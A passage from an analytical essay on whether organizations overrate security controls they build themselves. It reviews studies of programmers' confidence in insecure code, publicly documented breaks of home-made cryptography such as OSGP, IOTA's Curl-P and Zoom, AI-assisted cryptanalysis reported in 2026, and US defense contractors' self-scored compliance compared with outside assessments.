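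At the end, participants looked at their code again and rated how strongly they agreed that they had solved each task securely. In 78 of the 396 working solutions, or 19.7%, the participant thought the code was secure but the reviewers found that it wasn't. Some of the 396 were secure, so the share of insecure solutions that participants wrongly trusted must be higher. If half of the 396 were insecure, for example, it would be 39%.

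Acar and colleagues didn't report the opposite error, doubting secure code. Their figure therefore shows that many programmers were too confident, but not that the group was overconfident on average. Neither the choice of library nor a background in security had a statistically significant effect on how often programmers believed insecure code was secure.

The experiment also happened to compare self-built parts with ready-made ones. To protect a key with a password, a program should first run the password through a deliberately slow calculation, which hinders attackers who try millions of guesses. One library, PyNaCl, had no function for this. Of the 29 people who used it for the task, 17 wrote an insecure version of their own, often a single fast calculation. Another library, cryptography.io, had a well-documented function, and only 3 of its 39 users wrote an insecure substitute. But 10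 of the 39 misused the function by giving it a fixed value where it needed a random one.

### Storing passwords

A website should store a salted hash of each password, never the password itself. To make one, it adds random data, called a salt, to the password and runs the result through a hash function, a calculation that is easy to run and very hard to reverse. In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017) gave 20 computer science students up to a day to add a registration page to a social network. They told half of the students to store the passwords securely and told the other half that the study was about how easy certain programming tools were to use.

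None of the ten students in the second group stored passwords securely. Of the ten who were told to store them securely, seven at least hashed them, and four met the researchers' standard, which followed industry practice.

The students judged their own work fairly well. The 13 who had stored no hashed passwords all said that their solution was insecure. One of them, who had been told to store the passwords securely, explained the omission by saying, "I'm lazy." The other seven all thought their solution was secure. Four were right, one narrowly missed the standard, and two were badly wrong, including one who had chosen MD5, an outdated hash function, because he had used it before. Most of the insecure code therefore came from students who hadn't thought about security or hadn't bothered with it, and only a little came from students who overrated their work.

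However, the researchers asked for these opinions after a survey about secure password storage, and one student said that the survey made them notice the omission. Without it, some students would have handed in an insecure page without considering whether it was safe. An organization can end up relying on an unsafe control in the same way, without anyone having overrated it.

Many of the students said they would have done better at a real company. One expected a supervisor to help: "There is definitely another person that understood these kinds of things." To find out whether real work made a difference, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, posed as a start-up that had just lost its developer. They hired 43 freelancers to write the registration code for a photo-sharing site and offered each either €100 or €200.

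Again, asking for security had a significant effect on whether the freelancers stored passwords securely, while offering more money had no detectable effect. Some freelancers relied on Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021), which reviews this research, notes that the freelancers had a wider range of misconceptions than the students. Several freelancers said afterwards that they would have stored passwords securely without being asked, although their first submissions were insecure. They may have overrated their own habits or just wanted to look good to a client.

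The researchers, posing as a start-up, deliberately checked the work as a client who knows little about security might. When a freelancer submitted code that stored readable passwords, they asked for secure storage, then accepted anything that looked scrambled. A real client like this could receive Base64, see gibberish in the database and conclude that the passwords were safe. The organization would then be overconfident in the control because nobody there could test it, whatever the programmer believed.

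### Teams that attacked each other's programs

The researchers in the password studies inspected the code themselves, but Ruef, Hicks and colleagues (2016), in *Build It, Break It, Fix It*, had rival teams inspect it. They ran three contests in 2015 with 116 teams, many of them experienced programmers who had just taken online courses in secure software and cryptography. Each contest had three phases of about two weeks.

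1. Teams wrote a program to a published specification and earned points for correct, fast code. One task was a tamper-proof log of who enters and leaves an art gallery. The other was a cash machine and a bank computer that exchange messages while an attacker intercepts them.
2. Teams received one another's source code and looked for faults. They had to prove each fault with a test that the organizers' software could check. Security flaws cost the builders up to four times as many points as ordinary errors.
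3. Builders repaired their programs and regained points when several reports turned out to describe the same fault.

Attackers found a security flaw in nearly every cash machine program. The builders knew that rivals would read and attack their code, which is more warning than most companies' programmers get. But the contest also rewarded speed, and some teams gave up protection to get it.

Attacking teams that had also built a working program found about five more security flaws on average than teams that hadn't. The teams that had built one may have been better programmers, but the result fits the circus study, in which people who made acts were good judges of other people's acts.

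Builders fixed about 35% of the reported bugs in the gallery contest and 45% in the cash machine contest, and many teams fixed none. Ruef and colleagues suspect that teams with no chance of a prize, and students who had already earned enough points to pass, had little to gain from more repairs. The low repair rates therefore may not show that builders had too much faith in their own work.

Votipka, Fulton and colleagues spent six months examining 94 programs from four of these contests for *Understanding security mistakes developers make* (2020), and found 182 distinct flaws. One of the four contests included a third task, which was to build a database with rules about who may read what.

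| Source of the flaw | Programs affected (of 94) | Flaws |
|---|---|---|
| The team left out a necessary protection | 47 | 72 |
| The team tried to add a protection but misunderstood how | 53 | 71 |
| The team understood the protection but made a slip | 20 | 39 |

Of the programs, 78% had a flaw from one of the first two sources, and 21% had one from a slip. In a typical slip, a program checked each message against a list of earlier ones, to stop an attacker from resending an old message, but never added anything to the list. In a typical misunderstanding, a team used a library that encrypts a database and detects tampering, but switched off the tamper detection to gain speed. The team may have thought that a broader check was still running.

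Security training did not reliably stop programmers from leaving out protections. According to *Build It, Break It, Fix It Contests* (2020), many competitors had just finished a 24-week series of security courses. Votipka and colleagues read the lecture slides and found that the slides covered every protection the tasks needed. Even so, 55% of the teams from those courses left out at least one of the less obvious protections.

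These results bear on how much an outside check can find. Rival teams exploited 140 of the 182 flaws, and the researchers found the other 42 themselves, so the rivals' combined *d* was about 0.77, or less if the researchers also missed some. It was 0.97 for slips but only 0.71 for omissions and misunderstandings. The rivals may have noticed more flaws than they exploited, since a team got credit only if it demonstrated an attack. But an organization shouldn't expect testers hired for a week to match a field that averaged 27 teams per contest.

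### Teams that wrote their own cryptography

Only two of the 94 teams invented their own encryption, and rivals broke one of the two schemes. One team had more or less reinvented WEP, an early standard for protecting wireless networks whose weaknesses are described on Wikipedia. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and there is much more evidence on home-made ciphers in released products.

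Ruef and colleagues describe another team that wrote its own code for RC4, an existing cipher. The team added no randomness, so similar transactions produced similar encrypted messages. An attacker noticed this and altered a message in transit to change a withdrawal amount. The teams whose programs best resisted attack mostly used encryption libraries that left them few choices to make. To break one of their programs, an attacker would have had to break a library that thousands of others rely on.

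Most of the flawed programs used standard ciphers too, but had errors in the code around the ciphers. Some programmers encrypted the data but forgot to protect it from tampering. In 18 programs, the encryption used a fixed value where it needed an unpredictable one.

Shared tools seem to work best against slips. A later paper also titled *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Parker, Hicks and colleagues, 2020) found that programs in certain languages that prevent many memory errors were 11 times less likely to have a security flaw than programs in C or C++. When Ruef and colleagues left crashes out of their count, the choice of language no longer made a significant difference. A language can stop a programmer from writing past the end of a list, but not from leaving a tamper check out of the design.

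The contests show that trained, motivated people write insecure code, but they don't show whether those people were overconfident, because Votipka and colleagues studied the programs, not what the builders believed about them. A team that never thought of a protection probably didn't worry about leaving it out, while one that ran out of time may have known exactly what was missing.

### Code written with AI help

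In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) had 47 people, two-thirds of them undergraduates, write short pieces of code and asked how secure they believed their code was. The tasks included encrypting a text and keeping a program from opening files outside one folder. The study randomly assigned 33 participants to a group that could use an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model (not the company's later programming agent of the same name). The other 14 had no assistant, but everyone could search the web.

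The group with the assistant wrote insecure code more often on four of the five tasks, and was also more likely to believe that its code was secure. This fits poorly with the idea that people overrate controls because they made them, since the group without the assistant did more of the work itself but had less misplaced confidence. Perhaps a fluent answer from a machine is as reassuring as one's own effort, but a comparison group of 14 is too small to tell.

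Other researchers found a smaller effect on the code itself. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues in which programmers with an assistant wrote only 10% more security bugs than those without. The programmers worked in C, and Perry and colleagues got mixed results on their one C task. Many developers also don't trust these tools blindly. In an industry survey cited in the same paper, 56.4% of software professionals said that AI assistants commonly make insecure suggestions.

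The assistants in both experiments are several generations old, so their flaw rates are weak evidence about current coding agents. Better agents could make developers' trust more justified, or they could lead developers to stop checking the code. Models also repeat each other's mistakes, so having one model review another's code is a weaker check than it may seem.

### From programmers to organizations

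The second part of the claim was that people who build a control think it is safer than tests show. Among these experiments, Acar and colleagues provide the best support for this. About a fifth of all working solutions in their study were insecure even though participants believed they were secure. But the password study points to a different problem, because most of the students who wrote insecure code knew it was insecure when asked.

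A security team at a large company differs from all of these groups. Acar and colleagues sent more than 52,000 invitations and recruited 256 unpaid volunteers. Their tasks were short, and nobody had to maintain the code afterwards or answer for a breach. Over several years, a professional team can learn from attacks and correct its opinion of a control, but it can also grow attached to the control or stop noticing its faults.

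The participants also had no colleagues to review their code before the researchers judged it. Review would catch some of the flaws, especially the slips. It might also make programmers less careful, if they expect the reviewer to handle security and the reviewer assumes they already have. None of these studies tested the effects of review, or looked at whether confident builders turn down outside checks, which is the third link.

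None of these experiments had programmers rate a stranger's code alongside their own, so they don't show whether programmers trust their own code more than other people's. Researchers could test this as the portfolio experiment did, by having each programmer rate their own solution and a stranger's solution to the same task before an expert attacks both.

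## The record of home-made cryptography

Only two teams in the programming contests invented their own encryption, but companies have shipped home-made cryptography in products that millions of people use. Outside researchers have examined some of it and published what they found.

### A digest for electricity meters

The Open Smart Grid Protocol (OSGP) is a set of rules for messages between electricity companies and smart meters. By 2015 more than four million meters and similar devices used it, according to Threatpost's *Weak Homegrown Crypto Dooms Open Smart Grid Protocol*. OSGP uses the RC4 cipher to hide the content of each message, and a function called the OMA Digest to compute a short tag from the message and a secret key. The receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the tags differ, which should stop anyone without the key from altering a command on its way to a meter.

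RC4 was an old public cipher that cryptographers had advised against for years. The home-made OMA Digest was much worse. The University of Passau's *Who can hijack your smart meter?* describes how Philipp Jovanovic and Samuel Neves attacked it. The attacker intercepts an encrypted message, changes it slightly, sends it on and watches whether the receiver accepts it. With a sound digest, the receiver would almost always refuse, and the attacker would learn nothing useful from the refusal. With the OMA Digest, whether the receiver accepted the message depended on individual bits of the secret key, and the attacker needed an average of 168 altered messages to work out the whole key. Because the protocol derived its RC4 keys from the same secret, the attacker could then read the traffic as well as forge it.

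Jovanovic and Neves worked from the protocol's design and did not try the attacks on a real grid. They told members of the OSGP Alliance, the industry group behind the protocol, about the attacks in November 2014 and presented their paper in March 2015. Every reviewer had remarked on how simple the attacks were, and Jovanovic was surprised that the conference accepted the paper.

The digest's wide use shows that people relied on it, but not how confident its designers were or whether they had tested it. Most of the organizations at risk hadn't designed the digest themselves. An electricity company that bought OSGP meters was trusting a control that somebody else had built and many others used, yet the digest had a flaw that specialists considered easy to find.

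### IOTA's hash function

IOTA is a cryptocurrency for connected devices such as sensors and cars. Its developers designed their own hash function, Curl-P, and used it to sign payments. An IOTA user signs the hash of a payment, not the payment itself, so the scheme is safe only if nobody can find a collision, which is a pair of payments with the same hash.

The developers published Curl-P's source code but no formal specification or analysis. In *Cryptanalysis of Curl-P and Other Attacks on the IOTA Cryptocurrency*, Heilman, Narula and colleagues (2020) describe breaking it with what they call a very simple application of a technique others had published in 1991. Using 80 processor cores, they could create two valid payments with the same hash in under 20 seconds on average. An attacker could get a victim to sign a harmless payment, then attach the signature to the other payment, which sent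 the money elsewhere.

Some of the researchers told the developers in July 2017. On August 7 the developers stopped using Curl-P for signatures, and one exchange halted IOTA deposits and withdrawals for about three days during the change. But the developers disputed that users had been in danger, for several reasons:

- In IOTA, they argued, an attacker doesn't choose what the victim signs. The researchers responded by extending the attack to shared accounts, where one owner prepares a payment for another to sign.
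- They also argued that the coordinator, a program they ran to approve every payment, would have stopped most attacks. Its code was secret. Heilman and colleagues had studied only the signatures and could not rule this out.
- The IOTA team also maintained that the flaw was deliberate. It had put a breakable function into the code so that anyone who copied IOTA to run a fraudulent currency would end up with a useless product.

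Joi Ito wrote in *Our response to "A Cryptocurrency Without a Blockchain"* that Curl-P's author, Sergey Ivancheglo, later said instead that an AI had written the function. Ito found neither explanation convincing, but he was not a neutral judge, because he directed the MIT Media Lab, where several of the researchers worked.

Outsiders can't tell whether the flaw in Curl-P was deliberate, as the developers claimed, and the developers had a strong motive after the break to deny having been wrong. If the claim was false, they had trusted a hash function that a routine attack could break. If it was true, they overrated the coordinator rather than Curl-P, or at least asked users to depend on another self-built control that no outsider could inspect.

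Heilman and colleagues also compared the strength IOTA claimed for its signature scheme with their own calculation. At the lowest of three security levels, IOTA claimed that one kind of forgery would take about 128 bits of work, where each extra bit doubles the attacker's task. The researchers put it at no more than 116 bits, or roughly 5,700 times less work. The error did no harm, because nobody could carry out an attack of even that size. This is a rare case where the makers' figure for a control can be compared with an outside one. Ivancheglo replied that this weakness was intentional too.

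### Zoom's meeting encryption

Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption for its video meetings since at least June 2016, according to the US Federal Trade Commission's *Zoom Video Communications, Inc.; Analysis to Aid Public Comment* (2020). With end-to-end encryption, only the people in a meeting can decrypt it, not the company carrying the data. Zoom also advertised AES, the standard cipher for most internet traffic, with 256-bit keys.

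Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, tested these claims in *Move Fast and Roll Your Own Crypto* (2020). The researchers recorded the traffic from their own Zoom meetings and found a single 128-bit key in the app's memory that could decrypt everyone's audio and video. Zoom's servers had generated the key, so the company could have decrypted the meeting too. In a test call between the United States and Canada, a server that appeared to be in Beijing sent the key to one of the participants.

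Zoom's claim about its key length was false, but the shorter key was not much of a danger, because nobody can try every 128-bit key. Zoom's use of AES in a mode called ECB was a more serious weakness. ECB encrypts each 16-byte block separately with the same key, so identical blocks produce identical output and patterns in the data survive. A picture of a penguin encrypted this way still looks like a penguin. In *Zoom Cryptography and Authentication Problems* (2020), Steven Bellovin doubted that anyone but a major intelligence agency could exploit this in Zoom's case. He expected home-made cryptography to have flaws, but he called Zoom's "errors I'd find unacceptable in an introductory undergraduate class."

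Zoom at first replied that its critics misunderstood its encryption. Two days before Citizen Lab published its report, the company was still explaining that by "end-to-end" it meant encryption between each user's device and Zoom's own servers. On the day of the report, Zoom's chief executive accepted in *Response to Research From University of Toronto's Citizen Lab* (Yuan, 2020) that the company could do better on its encryption design. He said it was working with outside experts and blamed the Beijing server on a mistake made while adding capacity in a hurry. Citizen Lab's *FAQ on Zoom Security Issues* (2020) lists a third-party security review among the company's promises. Zoom also moved to 256-bit AES in a mode that resists tampering, as Schneier on Security's *Securing Internet Videoconferencing Apps* noted.

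The FTC alleged that Zoom had misled users and given them a false sense of security. *FTC Gives Final Approval to Settlement with Zoom* (Dissent, 2021) reports that the final order requires Zoom to have its security program assessed every two years for 20 years by an independent party that the FTC can approve. The order also forbids Zoom to misrepresent its security, but it still allows Zoom to design its own encryption.

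Zoom's claims are hard to see as honest overconfidence in a clever design, because engineers can look up the length of a key and know whether their own servers generate it. The marketing staff may not have asked the engineers, or the company may have known and not cared. Zoom had the engineering skill to do careful work but used it on convenience. Rohit Chopra, an FTC commissioner who thought the settlement too weak, pointed out how much effort the company had spent on a hidden program that spared Mac users one extra click.

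### Three more services

The messaging app Telegram uses a home-made protocol called MTProto. In *Four Attacks and a Proof for Telegram*, Albrecht, Mareková and colleagues (2023) found weaknesses in it, including some in the step where the app and the server agree on a key. They also proved that a slightly altered version of the part that encrypts messages is secure, under previously unstudied assumptions about its components. This result is better than the other cases would suggest, although it took a team of specialists to establish it.

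A sound protocol doesn't protect people whose apps implement it badly. Von Arx and Paterson (2022), in *On the Cryptographic Fragility of the Telegram Ecosystem*, examined third-party Telegram software and found three programs that would accept messages an attacker had recorded and resent. Programmers are more likely to write their own implementation of a protocol that one company invented, because widely used protocols have ready-made, well-tested libraries.

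Kenneth Paterson and colleagues at ETH Zurich also found serious attacks on MEGA, a file storage service, and Threema, a Swiss messaging app. Both companies had promised for years that they could not read customers' data. Whoever controlled MEGA's servers could recover a user's private key after the user had logged in enough times. Threema had taken its ciphers from a respected library, and most of the flaws were in the protocols it had built around them.

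### Building around a sound cipher

An organization that uses a vetted cryptographic library still has to decide how to generate and store keys, how to confirm who is at the other end, which mode to run the cipher in, and how to detect messages that have been changed or sent twice. These decisions amount to designing a security system, even if the organization doesn't write its own cipher. Zoom made mistakes in this kind of decision while using AES, one of the most closely studied ciphers in the world.

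IOTA's replacement for Curl-P is another example. The developers switched to a hash function based on Keccak, a well-studied public design, but kept the rest of their signature scheme. A couple of months later, in October 2017, somebody found that whenever a certain value occurred in the hash, the signature revealed enough of the private key to forge other parts of the signature. The developers moved the money at risk into their own accounts, and users had to apply to get it back.

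Public flaw records show how common such errors are. Lazar, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Why does cryptographic software fail?*, sorted 269 cryptographic flaws that people had reported between January 2011 and May 2014. Only 7 were in code for basic components such as ciphers, and 39 were in libraries that combine those components. The other 223, or 83%, were in individual applications. The commonest of these were:

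| Mistake in an application | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Sending, storing or logging sensitive data without encrypting it | 79 |
| Not checking properly that a server is genuine | 42 |
| Using a weak or outdated cipher | 35 |
| Writing a secret key into the program itself | 25 |

Lazar and colleagues describe the 83% as misuse of libraries, but that description doesn't quite fit the 79 cases in which the programmer encrypted nothing. Like the students who never hashed their passwords, those programmers left out a protection rather than overrating one.

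Cryptographic libraries have many flaws too. Blessing, Specter and Weitzner (2021), in *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto*, collected 312 from eight widely used libraries between 2010 and 2020. Of the flaws they could classify, 27.2% were cryptographic, a broad category that includes poor random numbers and badly managed keys. Errors in handling memory, such as reading past the end of a stored message, made up 37.2%. Among the most severe flaws, the cryptographic share was only 4% to 11%, depending on the scoring system. In the later version, *Cryptography in the Wild* (2024), the overall cryptographic share was almost unchanged at 27.5%. Another 19.4% were side channels, which leak secrets through signals such as how long a calculation takes.

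An organization that writes its own cryptographic library may get the cryptography wrong, and it will probably also make ordinary programming errors, which do unusual damage in this kind of code. OpenSSL, the most widely used library, gained about one known flaw for every thousand lines of code added. In the three libraries with usable dates, half of the flaws had been open to attack for more than four years before a fix came out. Far fewer people would be looking for such errors in a company's private library.

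All eight libraries in the 2021 paper are public, so despite its title, it doesn't compare home-made libraries with shared ones. Its closest comparison is between OpenSSL and two of its offshoots. Google made one of them, BoringSSL, for its own use by deleting about 70% of OpenSSL's code. Of 59 flaws later found in OpenSSL, 24 did not affect BoringSSL. An organization with Google's resources may therefore gain something by maintaining its own smaller version of a shared tool, though the comparison leaves out any new flaws that Google's engineers introduced.

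Blessing and colleagues checked the projects' own records and found that the official database badly undercounted BoringSSL's flaws. The raw counts, 1 recorded flaw for BoringSSL and 153 for OpenSSL, are therefore too favorable to BoringSSL. A private tool may have few known flaws only because few people looked or nobody filed a report, so a short list is a poor reason to trust it.

### Open competitions

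The US government chooses ciphers for public use very differently. Its standards agency, NIST, invites designs from anyone, publishes them, and gives the world's cryptographers years to attack them before it picks a winner. AES came out of such a competition in 2001. Two Belgian cryptographers designed it, a team smaller than most companies' engineering departments. Nobody has broken the full cipher in the quarter century since.

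NIST has since run competitions for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers that could break most signature schemes in use today. One candidate, SIKE, had been through years of public review when researchers broke it completely in 2022. The attack took an hour on a laptop, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Several other candidates also turned out to be insecure.

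SIKE shows that public review does not prove a design secure. In the earlier arithmetic, *d* for several years of expert review is high but clearly below 1, and it is lower for newer mathematics that fewer people understand. Still, the researchers broke SIKE before NIST had made it a standard. If a company had invented SIKE for its own products and kept it secret, it would have had the same flaw, and customers would have been relying on it.

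### Origin or scrutiny

Putting the cases side by side suggests that who designed a system matters less than when others examined it.

| Design | When outsiders published their main analysis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OSGP's digest | After millions of devices used it | Broken with about 168 altered messages |
| IOTA's Curl-P | After people held money in it | Broken in seconds, then replaced |
| Zoom's meeting encryption | After it had hundreds of millions of users | Elementary errors, then replaced |
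| Telegram's protocol | After it had hundreds of millions of users | Attacks, repairs and partial proofs |
| AES | Before adoption | Full cipher still unbroken |
| SIKE | Before adoption | Completely broken |

Signal, another messaging app, is the best evidence that a self-built design can earn trust. A small team went against the advice on home-made cryptography by inventing its own protocol instead of adopting an existing standard. But the team published the design, academic cryptographers analyzed it and found no major flaws, and much larger companies then adopted it. *Secure Messaging* (Paterson, 2022), a lecture on good, bad and ugly examples, presented Signal as the good one and Telegram as the ugly one, although both companies had designed their own protocols.

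Outside analysis and the repairs that followed it have also made Telegram easier to trust, although its designers are the same as before. In *Analysis of the Telegram Key Exchange*, Albrecht, Mareková and colleagues (2025) built a formal model of the key exchange, where they had earlier found a weakness, and proved it secure. The proof applies to their description of the protocol, which differs in places from the real one.

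However, the table can't separate the effect of outside scrutiny from that of the designers' skill. The people who enter NIST's competitions are mostly professional cryptographers, while a specialist would have spotted the errors in Zoom and OSGP at once. Skilled designers also tend to seek out review. If Zoom had hired a good cryptographer, it might have avoided ECB without any outside check. Expertise probably prevents the crude errors, while attacks by outsiders find the subtle ones. Home-made designs tend to lack both, and being home-made probably adds little risk beyond that.

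A larger problem is that nobody knows how many private ciphers are secure. Suppose companies use 1,000 of them and researchers have published breaks of 20. Those 20 could be a fifth of 100 weak ciphers or about 2% of 900, and the published record would be the same. Researchers also probably choose systems that look suspicious or have many users, so the ones they break aren't typical.

This makes private ciphers look worse than they are, but many weak ones must be missing from the record as well. Academics get little credit for easy attacks on obscure ciphers, as Jovanovic's surprise at getting published suggests, and criminals who break a cipher have no reason to announce it. The published breaks show that experienced companies can ship badly flawed cryptography and keep it in use for years, but not how often they do.

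### What AI changed in 2026

Few people have ever been able to attack ciphers, which is why so many private designs went unexamined. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had improved on the best known attacks against two public designs. The cryptographer Matthew Green judged the two results very differently from each other in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), on the blog A Few Thoughts on Cryptographic Engineering.

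He considered the attack on HAWK serious. HAWK, a candidate in NIST's latest competition for digital signatures, had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. The model took about 60 hours to find an attack that halves the effective length of HAWK's keys. For a small practice version of the scheme, this cut the expected work from about 18 billion billion steps to about 275 billion, and the attack code runs in a few hours. HAWK's designers could restore its strength by doubling the key length, but its selling point was being compact and fast. The Hacker News (2026) reported that they confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme on July 29, the day after the announcement.

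The other result was an attack on a weakened version of AES that scrambles the data 7 times instead of 10. Anthropic calculated that it was 200 to 800 times faster than earlier attacks. Green thought it was a small step, and he wasn't sure how much of the speedup would remain in practice, because nobody can run the attack. The victim would have to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages, a 32-digit number, all chosen by the attacker.

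Green expects ciphers like AES to hold up fairly well, because their designers deliberately make them messy and hard to untangle. He is more worried about public-key cryptography, which uses a public key and a matching secret one. It depends on a handful of neat mathematical problems, and he doubts that enough people have studied them to be sure that no good attacks remain. He was struck that the HAWK attack used no new mathematics. The model applied existing tools more thoroughly than anyone had before.

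A private cipher has been studied far less than HAWK, so it is probably more exposed to this kind of thorough search. The person directing the HAWK work was not a specialist in that branch of cryptography, and the computing cost about $100,000. An attack as simple as the one on OSGP's digest would presumably cost much less. Anthropic also reported a practical attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices that has been studied less than AES. The attack runs in under an hour on a desktop computer, while the best earlier attack on 13 rounds was far from practical. The full cipher remains unbroken, but each year a company has less reason to assume that nobody will bother to examine its design.

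The same tools could give self-built cryptography the examination it has lacked. Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) describes CryptanalysisBench, a benchmark that academics developed with Anthropic to measure how well AI models attack a set of ciphers. The academics suggest using it to stress-test new schemes before deployment. A company that runs a model on its own cipher still isn't getting an outside check, since it chooses the model, writes the instructions and decides when to stop. But the model may well find holes that the company's engineers missed.

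A search that finds nothing will be harder to interpret. When Anthropic's researcher first asked Claude to attack AES, it replied that there was nothing easy to find in the most-studied cipher in existence. It found the improved attack only after the researcher had insisted several times that it look for something new. A company whose researcher gave up sooner would have recorded that the search found no improved attack.

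Models also produce attacks that don't work. Green finds them better at producing results that look real than results that are real. Anyone can check an attack that runs from start to finish, like the one on HAWK, by seeing whether the code recovers the key. The model found the AES attack in about a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. A company without a cryptographer may be unable to tell a real warning from a false one, and might dismiss both.

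Testing the model on ciphers that experts have already broken would give a company a rough estimate of *d*. But the estimate would probably be too high, because the model may have read about those attacks in training, and nobody has written about the company's own cipher.

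## Self-scored security compared with outside inspection

An organization that scores its own security leaves a record of how much it trusts that security, which can be checked against an outsider's score. Companies whose ciphers outsiders broke seldom left such a record. Outside reviews of AI labs' risk reports now allow this comparison for a handful of companies. US defense contractors, a far larger group, have scored themselves for years.

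About 200,000 companies supply the US Defense Department, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress. Those that handle controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, must meet the 110 security requirements in the NIST standard SP 800-171. Some are technical, such as requiring a second proof of identity after a password. Others are routine work, such as reviewing logs or keeping a written security plan.

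### A scale from −203 to 110

A contractor that meets every requirement scores 110. It loses 1, 3 or 5 points for each one it misses, depending on how much damage the gap could do. The possible deductions add up to 313, so a contractor that meets none of the requirements scores −203.

Contractors usually work out this score themselves, which the department calls a basic assessment. Slides from DIBCAC (2020), the department's team of assessors, describe two stricter kinds. In a medium assessment, the team reviews the company's documents. In a high assessment, it also watches staff at work to confirm that the controls work as described. Under a contract clause in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), the department posts its scores to the same database as the contractors' own scores, so the two should be directly comparable for any contractor that has both.

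A contractor can score itself far too high without being dishonest. NIST divides the 110 requirements into 320 objectives, and a company normally gets no credit for a requirement unless it meets every objective under it. Suppose each requirement had three objectives and a company met 95% of the objectives, with the gaps scattered at random. It would fully meet about 86% of the requirements (0.95³) and fail the other 14%, losing about 45 points. An assessor would give it about 65, while a manager who saw that nearly everything was in place might enter 110.

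### Audits before there were scores

The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019), requested by the Secretary of Defense, was an early outside inspection of contractors' security. Contractors had reported 248 cyber incidents in a little over three years. The auditors selected 26 contractors but could evaluate only nine, according to *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019), a notice from the defense industry association NDIA. The auditors found that contractors did not consistently use required controls such as multifactor authentication, although the deadline for meeting the standard had passed at the end of 2017. Inside Defense reported that the armed services and defense agencies had no process for checking compliance.

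The department didn't require contractors to submit scores until late 2020, so the auditors had no self-scores to compare with their findings. Some of the nine companies may have known they were behind. They had promised the controls to win work, and no one was going to check that the controls were in place.

The inspector general followed up in 2023 with a special report on common weaknesses. The report drew on five audits and five fraud investigations, according to National Law Review's *DoD IG Report Provides Insight into Common Missteps When Protecting CUI* (2024). Investigators open fraud cases because something already looks wrong, so the weaknesses in the report may be worse than a typical contractor's.

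### MORSECORP's two scores

In January 2021 MORSECORP, a Massachusetts company that works for the Army and Air Force, scored its own cybersecurity at 104 points. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142. MORSECORP admitted both facts in a $4.6 million settlement, according to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million to Settle Cybersecurity*. An article by the law firm Foley & Lardner, *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*, adds that the consultant found 78% of the required measures missing.

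| | MORSECORP's own score | Consultant's score |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 104 | −142 |
| Points lost, out of 313 | 6 | 252 |
| Requirements not met, out of 110 | 2 to 6 | About 86 |

A loose reading of the requirements can't easily explain the 246-point gap. With three objectives per requirement, as in the example above, a company would have to miss about four objectives in ten to score −142. Some controls may have lapsed in the 18 months between the two scores, and the consultant may have been strict. But MORSECORP admitted that until January 2021, the month it claimed a score of 104, it had no consolidated security plan for each of the systems involved.

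The admitted facts don't explain how the company arrived at 104. It left that score in the government's database for eleven months after the consultant's warning, and corrected it only in June 2023, three months after the government served a subpoena. During those months, anyone at the company who had read and accepted the consultant's result could no longer have believed the old score.

MORSECORP had hired the consultant itself, in May 2022, according to JD Supra. This fits poorly with the third step in the argument against self-built controls, that organizations skip outside checks because they feel sure of themselves. MORSECORP paid for an outside check but kept its score of 104 on file despite the alarming result. The consultant reported to the company, so the Army and Air Force continued to see the old score.

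### Misjudgment or misreporting

The Justice Department brought its case under the False Claims Act, which penalizes contractors who knowingly submit false claims for payment. The Act doesn't cover careful, honest mistakes, but its definition of "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a company can violate it even if no one was certain that a score was wrong.

The settlement was the ninth in a campaign against cyber fraud that the Justice Department announced in 2021, and the third to focus on knowing failures to meet NIST's requirements, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ’s Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025). Contractors who overrated themselves in good faith mostly won't appear in such cases, however many there are.

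Surveys are better evidence of what contractors believe. CyberSheath, which sells compliance services to them, has commissioned several. In an early one, ExecutiveGov reported, 81% of respondents said, based on a self-assessment, that they complied, but only 19% said they had tools for managing vulnerabilities. SP 800-171 requires contractors to look for vulnerabilities and fix them, so at least 62% of respondents claimed compliance without having tools for this work. Some may have done it by hand. But no contract depended on the survey, so respondents seem more likely to have misjudged their compliance than to have misreported it.

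Self-scores reached a record high in the 2026 survey, but only 65% of contractors were extremely or very confident that their score was accurate, down from 89% in 2025 and 94% in 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*. Perhaps the prospect of compulsory outside assessments had made companies look harder at their own work. About a third of contractors didn't firmly believe their own score. If an inspector lowered it, that would correct the paperwork but might not surprise their managers.

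The Cyber AB, the nonprofit that accredits outside assessors, must also meet SP 800-171 and had trouble scoring itself. It told the Defense Department that its self-assessments "lacked the necessary rigor and attention to detail" that a practice assessment and then an official one provided (Cyber AB, 2026). It pointed to a conflict of interest among technical staff, who know that their bosses may take every gap they report as a sign of poor work. The Cyber AB has an interest in promoting outside assessment, but it was admitting its own fault, and it presumably knows the standard better than most contractors do.

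Its explanation also makes the two kinds of error harder to tell apart. A technician may knowingly round a score up, and a chief executive who never hears about the gaps may then sincerely believe it. The technician has misreported and the executive is overconfident, but comparing the self-score with the inspector's score shows only the total error. To separate the two, a researcher could ask the staff for a confidential estimate shortly before an outside assessment. If the official self-score were higher than that estimate, the difference would point to misreporting. If the estimate were higher than the assessor's score, that difference would point to overconfidence.

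### Third-party certification on hold

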